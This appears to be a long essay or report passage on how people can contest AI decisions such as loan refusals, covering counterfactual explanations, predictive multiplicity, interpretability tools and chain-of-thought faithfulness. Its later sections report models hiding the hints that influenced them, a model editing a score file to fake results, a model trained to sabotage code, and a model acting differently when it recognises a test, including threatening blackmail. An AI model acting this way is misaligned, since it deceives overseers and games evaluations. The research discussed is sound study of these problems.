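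The argument is less secure for Anchors. In the German Credit data, the model refused everyone who had a low checking-account status and wanted to borrow for more than 31.5 months. Freiesleben and colleagues counter with a rule that people who borrow for that long should get the loan if they have good savings. If such a rule has no exceptions and the applicant satisfies it, then her own refusal is wrong, not just the decision in some similar case. Their counterexample avoids this result only because its applicant doesn't satisfy the rule. But this gap in the argument doesn't make Anchors more useful, because an applicant who did satisfy the rule could win with the rule and her savings statement alone. Her difficulty would be finding a rule without exceptions.

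Intuitions can also be wrong. A bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old because the younger one can't sign a binding contract. A very high income may go with irregular self-employment and a greater risk of default.

A model's error on a similar applicant might still persuade a bank to review its decision, which is all that Huang and Grote require of evidence for a challenge. But most models make errors on someone similar to most applicants, so a bank that reviewed every such decision would review almost all of them.

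### When a counterfactual is useful

Counterfactuals support a challenge better when the complaint is discrimination. A jobseeker who learns "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" doesn't need to show that the employer misjudged her ability, because the employer relied on something it had no right to consider.

Even then she needs the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine a model that rejects a woman who is not white. Changing only her race or only her sex would not change the decision, but the model would accept her if she were a white man. With three suspect characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each has only one alternative value.

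Standard software looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. For Kenji, a rejected job applicant, this might be one more year of experience, although he would also have got the job if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the fact about race even if the software measures a change of race as larger. That seems right, because somebody chose that measure, and it has no bearing on whether race should count.

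Some counterfactuals are evidence only when combined with other facts. Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after a personality test, could have used the statement "If you had scored better on the test, you would have got an interview", but he would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered the score and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same score might have no such reports.

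A model may also have learned a pattern that is sound in general but does not apply to a particular person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, will have chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so this reasoning doesn't apply to him.

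He would need to know a good deal of medicine to see this. Even then, he would not have shown that the prediction was wrong. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the model might have reached the right answer for a bad reason.

Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. An applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is wrong on file will notice the error only if the explanation happens to mention that ratio instead of, say, her savings.

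### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose that people should choose the counterfactuals themselves. A rejected applicant could submit a limited number of altered applications and see the model's output for each. Behm could have tested a better personality score first and then a different race. The employer would no longer decide which comparisons he saw, and he could use facts about himself that the employer did not know.

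Freiesleben and colleagues independently ask for much the same thing, which they call what-if access. The woman at the bank would need only one query, in which she resubmitted her application without the default to see whether the model's estimate fell below 10%. But she would first have to know about the default. Without her credit file, she might use all her queries to test different incomes and loan amounts.

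This is a general weakness of the proposal, and Huang and Grote compare it to a visit to the doctor. A patient with unexplained headaches knows her own habits better than anyone, but may not realise which of them matter. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a short document listing the features the model generally relies on most. They also want case workers, who know the model and earlier disputes, to help people choose their queries. A case worker who had read Behm's medical history and job reports would probably have told him to start with the personality test.

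Queries have to be limited to protect the model and other people's privacy, so applicants must choose between testing their most plausible suspicions and spreading their queries across different kinds of features. Case workers also cost money, and people who are already well off can game the model more easily. Huang and Grote don't say how much cost is acceptable. They offer the scheme as one practical option and warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap remedy that works by itself.

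The applicant would also need some assurance that her queries go to the same model that refused her. The bank could give her this assurance using the same cryptographic commitments and proofs that can show it applied one model to everyone.

### Explanations from an opponent

When a bank explains a refusal, it knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes. The bank can choose the explanation that suits it from many plausible ones, without having to lie.

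Researchers applied four explanation methods to the same model's prediction about one person in an income dataset. SHAP, which divides a score among the features, as in Tajouri and colleagues' loan example, gave great weight to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth. The methods measure different things, so neither result is necessarily a mistake, but the law rarely specifies which of those things a bank must measure.

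A single method also leaves room for choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, using a common type of opaque model and the German Credit data. SHAP compares an applicant with a reference group, and the bank chooses the group. In a toy example with two groups, which could be men and women, Bordt and colleagues compared a person first with her own group and then with everyone. This shifted almost all the weight from one feature to another.

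The bank can also influence the explanations through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even when the models agreed about a person, their SHAP breakdowns could be quite different. In another test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision about the applicant. These demonstrations used small public datasets, often with one person as the example, so they show only what a bank could do.

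Later work describes similar problems. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares models that make the same decision about the same input but weight its features differently. It also warns that such differences don't prove that the models work differently inside, because the weights are themselves only approximate. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give examples from credit scoring. One explanation cites stable employment, which the model never used. Another lists different "important" features when the software runs again with different random numbers. In the most worrying example, a bank tells a woman to increase her income, stay in her job for longer and borrow less, but deliberately doesn't tell her that it would have approved her if she were a man.

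That last explanation might be entirely true. An applicant can check a counterfactual with a single query, unlike a list of weights, but she won't learn from it what the bank left out. Huang and Grote argue that it is not enough for decision-makers to give whichever explanation best shows why they made the decision, as one proposal recommends. Even if race was not the main reason for a rejection, they think a person should be able to object that a different race would have changed the outcome.

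Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for a regulator who can run thousands of queries and look for unequal treatment across groups. It is less helpful to an applicant who has ten queries and no idea where to start. She could still learn something from an honest explanation, though she can't assume it contains everything she needs.

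### Proving that the data are wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues think that three other kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision. The simplest is proof that the bank used incorrect data. For example, a bank may confuse two people with the same name, list a debt twice, or fail to record that an applicant has changed jobs.

They prove that a decision is epistemically contestable if the model is correct, the applicant can show what her true features are, and the model would produce a different decision on those features. If the woman shows that the default is not hers and the model then estimates her risk at 7%, the bank has refused someone it should have accepted under its own rule.

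The theorem assumes that the model is right about everybody, which no model is. For the woman's case, it is enough that the model is right about her corrected application. The bank would find that hard to deny, since it would have accepted the same answer if her file had been correct from the start.

Correcting an applicant's file doesn't always change the outcome. If the bank has her old address but the model's estimate stays at 14% with the new one, she is entitled to a correction, but the error gives her no case for a loan. So she needs to see both her data and how correcting it affects the estimate.

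### Facts that the model never considered

A decision can be reasonable given the features in the model and still be wrong given everything else that is known. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a school accusing a student of using AI to write an essay. The text alone might give good grounds for a detection program to flag the essay. But if the student produces her handwritten notes and earlier drafts, a sensible teacher would change his mind.

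They call such facts overruling evidence, meaning information that would reverse the correct decision if the decision-maker took it into account. For example, an applicant might show that she has signed a contract for a much better job. The philosophical basis is the principle of total evidence, which Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947. Under this principle, people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

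Freiesleben and colleagues support the principle with a theorem. If one model makes the best possible use of some features, and another makes the best possible use of those features plus others, the second should make no more wrong decisions than the first. This holds if the bank refuses people whose risk is above 50%, but can fail at other thresholds.

For example, take 100 applicants who all appear to have a default risk of 8%. A bank that refuses anyone with a risk above 10% approves them all, and 8 of them default. Suppose the bank had instead learned beforehand that half have a risk of 12% and the other half 4%. It would have refused the 50 at higher risk, of whom 44 would have repaid, and approved the 50 at lower risk, of whom 2 would have defaulted, making 46 wrong decisions instead of 8.

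The new information is still worth having. A 10% limit makes sense if a default costs the bank nine times as much as turning away a good customer, and at that ratio the cost of the errors falls from 72 to 62. The theorem therefore holds if errors are weighted by their cost, but more evidence does not always mean fewer wrongful refusals.

Overruling evidence is also hard to use because the bank has no model that includes the new job, so nobody can run the application again. The applicant has to persuade a person that the job lowers her risk enough, and the two sides may end up negotiating. The bank will also reasonably suspect that applicants send only evidence that helps them. Freiesleben and colleagues think decision-makers should be especially willing to consider such evidence if the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is uncertain.

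### When equally good models disagree

Training a model involves many arbitrary choices, such as which random numbers the software starts with. Different choices produce different models, which may predict about equally well overall but disagree about one person. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity and the collection of models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

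*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) observes that if one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, the applicant may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this idea into a number. Suppose the bank's training procedure could have produced any of 100 equally good models, of which 62 refuse an applicant and 38 approve her. Only one of the two decisions can be correct given her features and the bank's threshold. If refusal is correct, 38 models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 62 are wrong. Either way, at least 38 of the 100 models are wrong:

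P(the procedure produces a model that is wrong about her) ≥ min(0.62, 0.38) = 0.38

The 38% figure describes the procedure before the bank knows which model it will get. It is not the chance that her refusal is wrong. Once the bank has refused her, the question is whether refusal is the correct decision in her case, and counting models can't answer that.

Suppose 1,000 applicants all have the same split of 62 to 38, and the bank draws a model at random for each. Suppose also that the bank should refuse 900 of them and approve 100. On average it will refuse 620 people, 62 of them wrongly, so 10% of the refusals are mistakes. It will approve the other 380, 342 of them wrongly. In total 404 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, which is consistent with the bound of 0.38, but most of the mistakes are approvals. If the bank should instead approve 900 and refuse 100, the bound is still 0.38, but 90%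 of the refusals are wrong.

The applicant can show that the bank's refusal depended on an arbitrary choice. The bank can answer this if it has good reason to think its model is better than the others. If it doesn't, it should reconsider her application using other information. But disagreement between the models doesn't by itself justify giving her the loan, because by the same argument the bank would have to refuse people whom its model happened to approve. Freiesleben and colleagues include multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversal, but it makes a much better case for review than for reversal.

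Multiplicity would not help the woman with the wrong credit file, because all 100 models would use the same default and might all refuse her. The theorem assumes that the data are correct. If the data are wrong, a score of zero may mean only that every model makes the same mistake.

### How much disagreement is there?

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues use the same calculation in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). They call the share of models in the minority the conflict ratio, which can range from 0 to 0.5. To estimate it, they suggest training a few hundred models with different settings and on different samples of the data, then keeping those that are accurate enough. This method works for any kind of model. They want developers to give the tool to organisations that use their systems, so that a person can take over the cases with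 high conflict.

One test used 500 small decision trees trained on data about defendants whom COMPAS had scored. For 48% of the people, at least one tree disagreed with the others. A separate method that can find every comparable tree of this kind produced more than 2 million and raised the figure to 52%, so the estimate from 500 trees was fairly close. However, a single dissenting tree among 500 gives a conflict ratio of only 0.002, so the 48% includes many people whose predictions may hardly have been in doubt.

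The result also depends on which models count as equally good. In a test on American employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted every model within 10 percentage points of the best one. The best model was right about 78% of the time, so one that was right about 68% of the time qualified. A bank could reasonably argue that such a model deserves less weight. Freiesleben and colleagues would include only models from the same selection process as the bank's own, which is a fairer comparison.

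A bank could manipulate this evidence too, by training thousands of models and varying only minor settings to get a reassuring number. Frohnapfel and colleagues created an artificial dataset in which half the people could be classified no better than by a coin toss. When they trained 10,000 models on one fixed sample, the models mostly agreed even about these people, but just 200 models trained on resampled data revealed far more of the disagreement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise points to the training data as a source of arbitrary outcomes. It would be safer for an outside auditor to decide how to produce the comparison models, without knowing who the applicant was.

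All these measures concern the model's output. A loan officer who makes the final decision might correct for the disagreement or never be affected by it. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), earlier research has mostly not tested whether differences between models affect the decisions people make with them.

### Holding the bank to its own rules

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the decision-maker is committed to the principles it states. A bank that says it lends to people who will repay should welcome proof that an applicant will repay, since the bank and the applicant both gain from a correct decision. But if the bank's real aim is to find customers who pay late and run up fees, proof that an applicant always pays on time would give it another reason to refuse her.

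They acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate. This matters for all three kinds of evidence, because the bank holds the file, runs the queries and trains the comparison models. Without an outside authority that can make the bank cooperate, an applicant may have a sound argument but be unable to get the facts to support it.

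Their definition of contestability also excludes ethical objections to the principles themselves. If employers used to pay women less, a model might correctly predict that women are more likely to default on large loans. If the bank refused a woman on this basis, her data would be accurate, and every equally good model might make the same prediction about her. The decision would be correct by the bank's own standards, even though it disadvantaged her because of past discrimination.

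## What do a model's internals and its written reasoning reveal about its reasons?

Methods such as LIME and counterfactual explanations work from a model's inputs and outputs. With large language models, researchers can also examine the computations inside the network and, for many models, the chain of thought, which is text the model writes as working before it answers.

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the woman's credit file and application, writes a page of reasoning about the application and recommends rejecting it. An auditor might want to examine the network, while the woman would probably rather have the written reasoning. Either could be useful if it contained something they could check or dispute.

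### Finding features in a network

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), people understand a network if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or do something else useful, such as control it. To reach this understanding, researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them.

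A network's internal state is made up of the activity of simple units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that represent something, such as a country or a verb tense. According to a widely used hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active at once.

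The most popular way to find features is sparse dictionary learning. Researchers record a network's activity on many texts, then train a small second network to rebuild that activity from a long list of candidate features, almost all of which are inactive for any one text. They label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. A circuit is a group of components that work together on a task. To test a suspected feature or circuit, researchers intervene by suppressing or replacing its activity, then check whether the output changes as they predicted.

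An auditor could use these methods to look for a feature that represents foreign nationality, suppress it, and see whether the bank's model still recommends refusal. But if she found no such feature, she could not conclude that the model ignores nationality. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, because the dictionary had missed much of that activity. The features in a dictionary also depend on the text used to train it. Dictionaries trained on general text usually had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations did.

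### Reading words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. The method doesn't require training a dictionary.

A language model processes text in stages called layers. If h is the activity at one layer and h_final the activity at the last, the researchers calculate how a small change in h would affect h_final, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

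J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They multiply the activity they want to read by J, then apply the model's usual final step, which turns activity into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say. The averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from what the model is about to write in one particular text.

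Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

The researchers repeated this test on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The replacement produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. They also built representations of the intermediate ideas without using the lens, and split each into the part the lens could describe and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they also stopped it from influencing the part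 the lens could describe.

This is good evidence that the words in the lens help to produce some answers. But the 70% success rate comes from short factual questions chosen for the purpose, and there is no comparable figure for everything a model does. In another test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and asked various questions about it. The model gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength.

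### What the lens can miss

The patterns that the lens picks out accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. They seem to matter most when a model has to name something or reason in several steps. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when the researchers asked it to continue a passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

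The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, although it affected only some of the answers. An auditor who saw "foreign" in the lens while the bank's model read an application would therefore have reason to test whether nationality affected the outcome, but no proof that it did.

The lens can also miss information that a model uses. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have tracked their length, yet the lens showed almost no numbers. A model might similarly penalise foreign names without the lens showing any word that reveals it.

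This could easily happen in lending. Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that when researchers removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text, the model almost entirely lost its ability to do multi-step reasoning. It still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Sorting applications into "approve" and "refuse" may resemble those tasks more than it resembles multi-step reasoning.

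### What a complete causal account would leave open

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and could trace every step from the woman's application to the recommendation, confirming each one by intervention. They might find that the model read the entry for a default, combined it with the size of the loan, estimated her risk as high and recommended refusal.

Suppose a second applicant has an identical file, but the default recorded in it really is his. The model performs the same computations for both applicants, so the account of those computations is also the same. But the bank had a good reason to refuse him but not her. The account therefore can't establish on its own whether a refusal is warranted.

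The account could reasonably start earlier. Researchers who traced the causes back beyond the model would find that the credit bureau matched the records by name, which would help the woman. But this counts in her favour only because people should answer for their own debts and not a stranger's, and a description of what caused the refusal doesn't supply that principle. It doesn't supply the rules that apply to the bank either. If one country lets lenders consider an applicant's age and another forbids it, the same computation could be lawful in the first and unlawful in the second.

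Müller favours Durán and Formanek's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to people who can't survey the steps of its justification. By that definition, a network could be opaque to an applicant even after researchers had traced all of it.

Causal evidence can settle more when the norm is about causes. If the law forbids a bank to rely on ethnicity, showing that ethnicity influenced the refusal proves a breach. The model may infer ethnicity from a name and an address even if the application doesn't mention it. An auditor who found the inferred feature could suppress it, leave the rest of the application unchanged, and see whether the decision changed. This would isolate the effect of ethnicity better than changing the name and address in a counterfactual query, because the address may also provide legitimate information, such as the value of a house.

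A trace could also expose a false reason. Suppose an employer tells an applicant that she was rejected for lack of experience. If suppressing the model's representation of her experience doesn't change the decision, but suppressing its representation of her employment gap reverses it, then the stated reason is false. The applicant has then shown that the employer must reconsider her without relying on a forbidden or concealed ground, though not that she should get the job.

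It would make little difference if the network represented moral ideas. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those patterns reversed most of the improvement, so they evidently contributed to it. But a model can rely on a representation of honesty and still do something dishonest, just as a sincere loan officer can make an unfair decision.

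### Planting a hint to test written reasoning

Written reasoning is useful to the woman because she can read it, whereas she can't run experiments on a neural network. If it includes the sentence "The applicant defaulted two years ago", she can answer that she didn't. But the model generates this text the same way it generates any other, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text faithfully explains the recommendation.

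To test the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers look for an acknowledgment of that influence in the chain of thought.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge what influences their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their main result was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When they trained models in a setting that rewarded using the hints, the models used them more but acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

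Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of hint that consisted of added text led to 10,276 switches to the suggested answer. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size did little to predict its rate.

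The results depended heavily on the judge. Young also used a procedure that first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and then passed unclear cases to three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
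| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission gave this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor is probably so wide because the second procedure accepted any matching phrase, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model might write that a professor favours answer C, state that it will solve the problem independently, and then argue for C. It has mentioned the professor but arguably not acknowledged following him. Such reasoning would mislead an applicant much as a loan officer would by noting a colleague's opinion and then claiming to have ignored it.

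These percentages can vary between tests of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The method also counts a model as influenced by a hint if it switched to the suggested answer for an unrelated reason and so had nothing to acknowledge. This matters most for hints that rarely changed the model's answer, such as the one about an earlier conversation.

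Still, the differences between hints should worry anyone who wants to use written reasoning in decisions about people. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to their own earlier answer or to an expert. Case files often contain similar material. A benefits claim may include the outcome of a previous claim or a caseworker's note calling the claimant unreliable. If either one swayed the model, the claimant might read a page of reasoning about her income without learning that it had.

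Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard test questions and found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. An auditor could test the bank's model by asking whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B, then whether B is a greater risk than A. If the model answers yes to both, its written reasoning supports a false conclusion in at least one case.

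### What reaches the applicant

Organisations might not show applicants the chain of thought. Young searched both the chains of thought and the final answers for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young takes this to suggest that models suppress what they have recognised. A more ordinary explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the working, and a word search is also crude. Whatever the cause, a bank that copied only the answer into its letter would often omit the influence that an applicant most needed to know about.

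The full text can be useful even if it is often unfaithful. Researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader of the reasoning can detect the behaviour they are looking for. Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that a chain of thought may be highly informative in this sense without describing the underlying computation exactly. The applicant has strong grounds for a review if the bank's model writes that she is a risk because her surname sounds foreign, but she learns very little if it writes nothing of the kind.

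Meek and colleagues, whom Young also cites, found that monitorability varies sharply between model families. Outsiders may also be unable to get the reasoning text. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) collected reasoning from nine models for *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning encrypted, so nobody outside the company could read it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied only summaries, and earlier research had found that such summaries can misrepresent the reasoning.

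### Cross-examining a model

Henselmans and colleagues studied whether models can defend what they say. They gave the nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer and let each model reach its own verdict. They then separately examined the reasoning each model produced before its verdict and the justification it presented to the reader.

A judge model first identified the type of argument in each text. Each type has standard critical questions. For example, if a bank's model argued that lending to an applicant would lead to a default, an examiner could ask how likely that is and what evidence supports it. The judge adapted the questions to the dilemma, and the original model answered them. Two judge models then scored the answers on whether their claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

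The models defended themselves fairly well, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. All eight models whose reasoning could be scored defended it slightly better than they defended their justifications. One might expect the reverse, since a justification is a polished text written for an audience. But the differences were small, and the largest advantage on any criterion was 0.037 when pooled across models.

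Part of that advantage may come from how the researchers set up the test. A model could see both texts when it defended its reasoning, but only the justification when it defended its justification. For most models the reasoning was also 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification, so the judges had more text in which to find support. Henselmans and colleagues argue that length alone doesn't explain the result. GLM 5.1 had the longest reasoning relative to its justification, yet the smallest advantage when the judges assessed its defence as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended the summary of its reasoning better than its justification, even though the summary was shorter. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled out the effect of the extra text shown to the defending model, and suggest repeating the test with similar help for models defending their justifications.

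Each model used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning in at least one dilemma out of five. The typical shift was from weighing values to predicting consequences. A single judge model classified all the arguments, so some of these shifts may reflect its inconsistency. But if the pattern holds, a person who reads only the justification may challenge an argument about consequences when the model had mostly relied on something else.

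A good defence is also weak evidence that a decision was right. The bank's model could answer every critical question about the decision to refuse the woman by citing the default in her file. Its answers would be relevant, consistent and believable even though the file is wrong and she never defaulted.

The scoring also creates a problem for contestability. Models lost marks mostly for qualifying their claims under questioning, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", and seldom for contradicting themselves. Such qualifications can look evasive in a debate, but a decision-maker ought to give way when an applicant raises a good objection. Henselmans and colleagues recognise this and call for tests that involve the people affected, so that a justified concession counts in a model's favour. A bank that chose its model by the present scores might pick the one least likely to concede, even to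 a good objection.

### Faults nobody thought to look for

Some researchers prefer systems whose explanations are faithful by construction, such as the argument graphs that Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) propose in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. A bank can't get such an explanation for a decision its current model has already made. People can, however, read the chain of thought or examine the network of models that organisations already use.

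These methods can also reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. An auditor who tests a model with queries has to suspect a fault first, such as bias against foreign names, and then prepare applications that differ in the applicant's name. A concept bottleneck shows only the concepts its designers chose. The J-lens ranks all the words in the model's vocabulary, so it can show the auditor a word they hadn't considered.

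Anthropic reports that, in pre-release testing, it asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model instead edited the file containing the score. As the model typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. As this model began responding to an ordinary programming request, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud". It showed nothing similar for an unmodified model.

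Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in a staged scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for those words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Auditors who send invented applications to a bank should therefore consider whether its model treats an obviously artificial application differently from a real one.

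Anthropic calls the lens an "imperfect tool". It works best for ideas that correspond to a single word, or part of a word, in the model's vocabulary. The main evidence for it comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Anthropic has released code for use on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one of them. To use the lens on a closed model, outsiders would need access to the model's internal activity, and even a bank that rents the model from a vendor may not have that access.

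An auditor who finds a suspicious word or sentence can follow up with more familiar tests. If "foreign" keeps appearing as the model reads certain applications, she can suppress the pattern, submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and compare the bank's past decisions about similar people. She would have to repeat the search whenever the bank changed its model. In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, while DeepSeek's newer V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9%. A bank could not have known that the newer model would do better before somebody tested it.

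## Why build these properties into the architecture instead of expecting them to emerge?

A scorecard's total is always the sum of the points it displays, even if somebody chose the points badly. This is an architectural guarantee because it follows from how the system's parts are connected, regardless of what any learned parts have learned. A language model's written reasoning may match what produced its recommendation, but nothing in the design ensures this. Faithful reasoning is therefore an emergent property, and people have to test for it again in every new model. Many researchers who design decision systems want architectural guarantees wherever possible. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, calls reliability "first and foremost, an architectural property".

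### The case for a separate part

Developers train models by rewarding outputs, such as forecasts that turn out to be right or answers that people rate highly. A bank that rewarded its model for accurate recommendations and persuasive letters would probably get both, but neither reward depends on whether the letter describes what produced the recommendation. Developers can also train for faithfulness. Ye and colleagues cite work that made models' reasoning more faithful this way, along with several studies that found models' reasoning was often unfaithful. Unfaithful explanations aren't inevitable, but a bank can't assume that training has prevented them.

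In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use a test from the philosophy of human control over machines that helps define an operative reason. A system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior. If the bank's model really refused the woman because of the default on her file, it should stop recommending refusal when someone deletes the default, unless something else in the file also warrants it. A system can pass this test for immediate reasons and fail it for broader ones. A self-driving car might slow correctly for every pedestrian but ignore its passenger's plan to arrive safely and not just quickly. A lending model could likewise respond to every figure in a file but ignore the bank's policy of not holding an illness against people.

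The next step concerns where such a policy is located. In an ordinary AI agent, one function, called the policy and written π, turns the agent's internal state b into an action a:

a = π(b)

If π is a neural network, the bank's wish to make money, its duty to treat people fairly and the trade-off between them are all encoded in the same parameters. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem and trace four faults to it. People can't find the grounds of a decision (opacity). Norms the network has absorbed only implicitly tend to fail in unfamiliar cases (brittleness). An applicant who objects to how much old defaults count has nothing specific to dispute, and the bank has no separate rule to amend (a contestability deficit). Finally, verifying that the system respects a norm requires testing the entire policy.

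This diagnosis conflates opacity with the contestability deficit. A scorecard also combines prediction and policy in one total, but everybody can read it, so opacity comes from the size of the network and not from flattening alone. The contestability deficit is more general and affects scorecards too. If a scorecard subtracts 30 points for a default, an applicant can't tell how much of that reflects the risk of another default and how much reflects the bank's decision to be strict, and each would call for a different objection.

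Jahn and colleagues conclude that designers should put the norms in a separate component that works out what is permissible, and have the system check every action against that component's results. The bank can then read and amend the norms regardless of what the network has learned. Baum and colleagues add a reason for writing norms down in advance. A manager conveys her priorities to a new employee through training and conversation, and can ask him whether he understands why a rule matters. An AI agent hasn't had a professional upbringing, and a conversation may not change how it behaves later. Human supervision can't make up for this when an agent handles dozens of messages an hour, because approving each action would remove the benefit of delegating, and reviewing only general patterns could miss harm until it had built up.

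### Three guarantees and what they assume

An architecture can guarantee that every action passes a check. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Craft to Constitution*, propose a system in which a fixed program takes back control after each step and applies the rules before the system can continue. A rule might require text from the language model to pass verification before the system can use an outside tool. They contrast this with commercial toolkits, which let developers add checks to a workflow but also let them leave checks out. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, similarly distinguishes between letting people override a decision and blocking it from taking effect until a person approves it.

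The guarantee holds only if the system has no other way to act and the checking program can recognise a forbidden action. A program can easily check whether a loan exceeds €10,000, but checking whether a letter misleads its reader is much harder. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings the check can only be probabilistic.

An architecture can also guarantee that the system computes its output from the reasons it displays. Scorecards and concept bottlenecks work this way, as do systems that apply a fixed rule to a set of arguments. The displayed reasons must also mean what their labels suggest, which they don't if a concept bottleneck has leakage.

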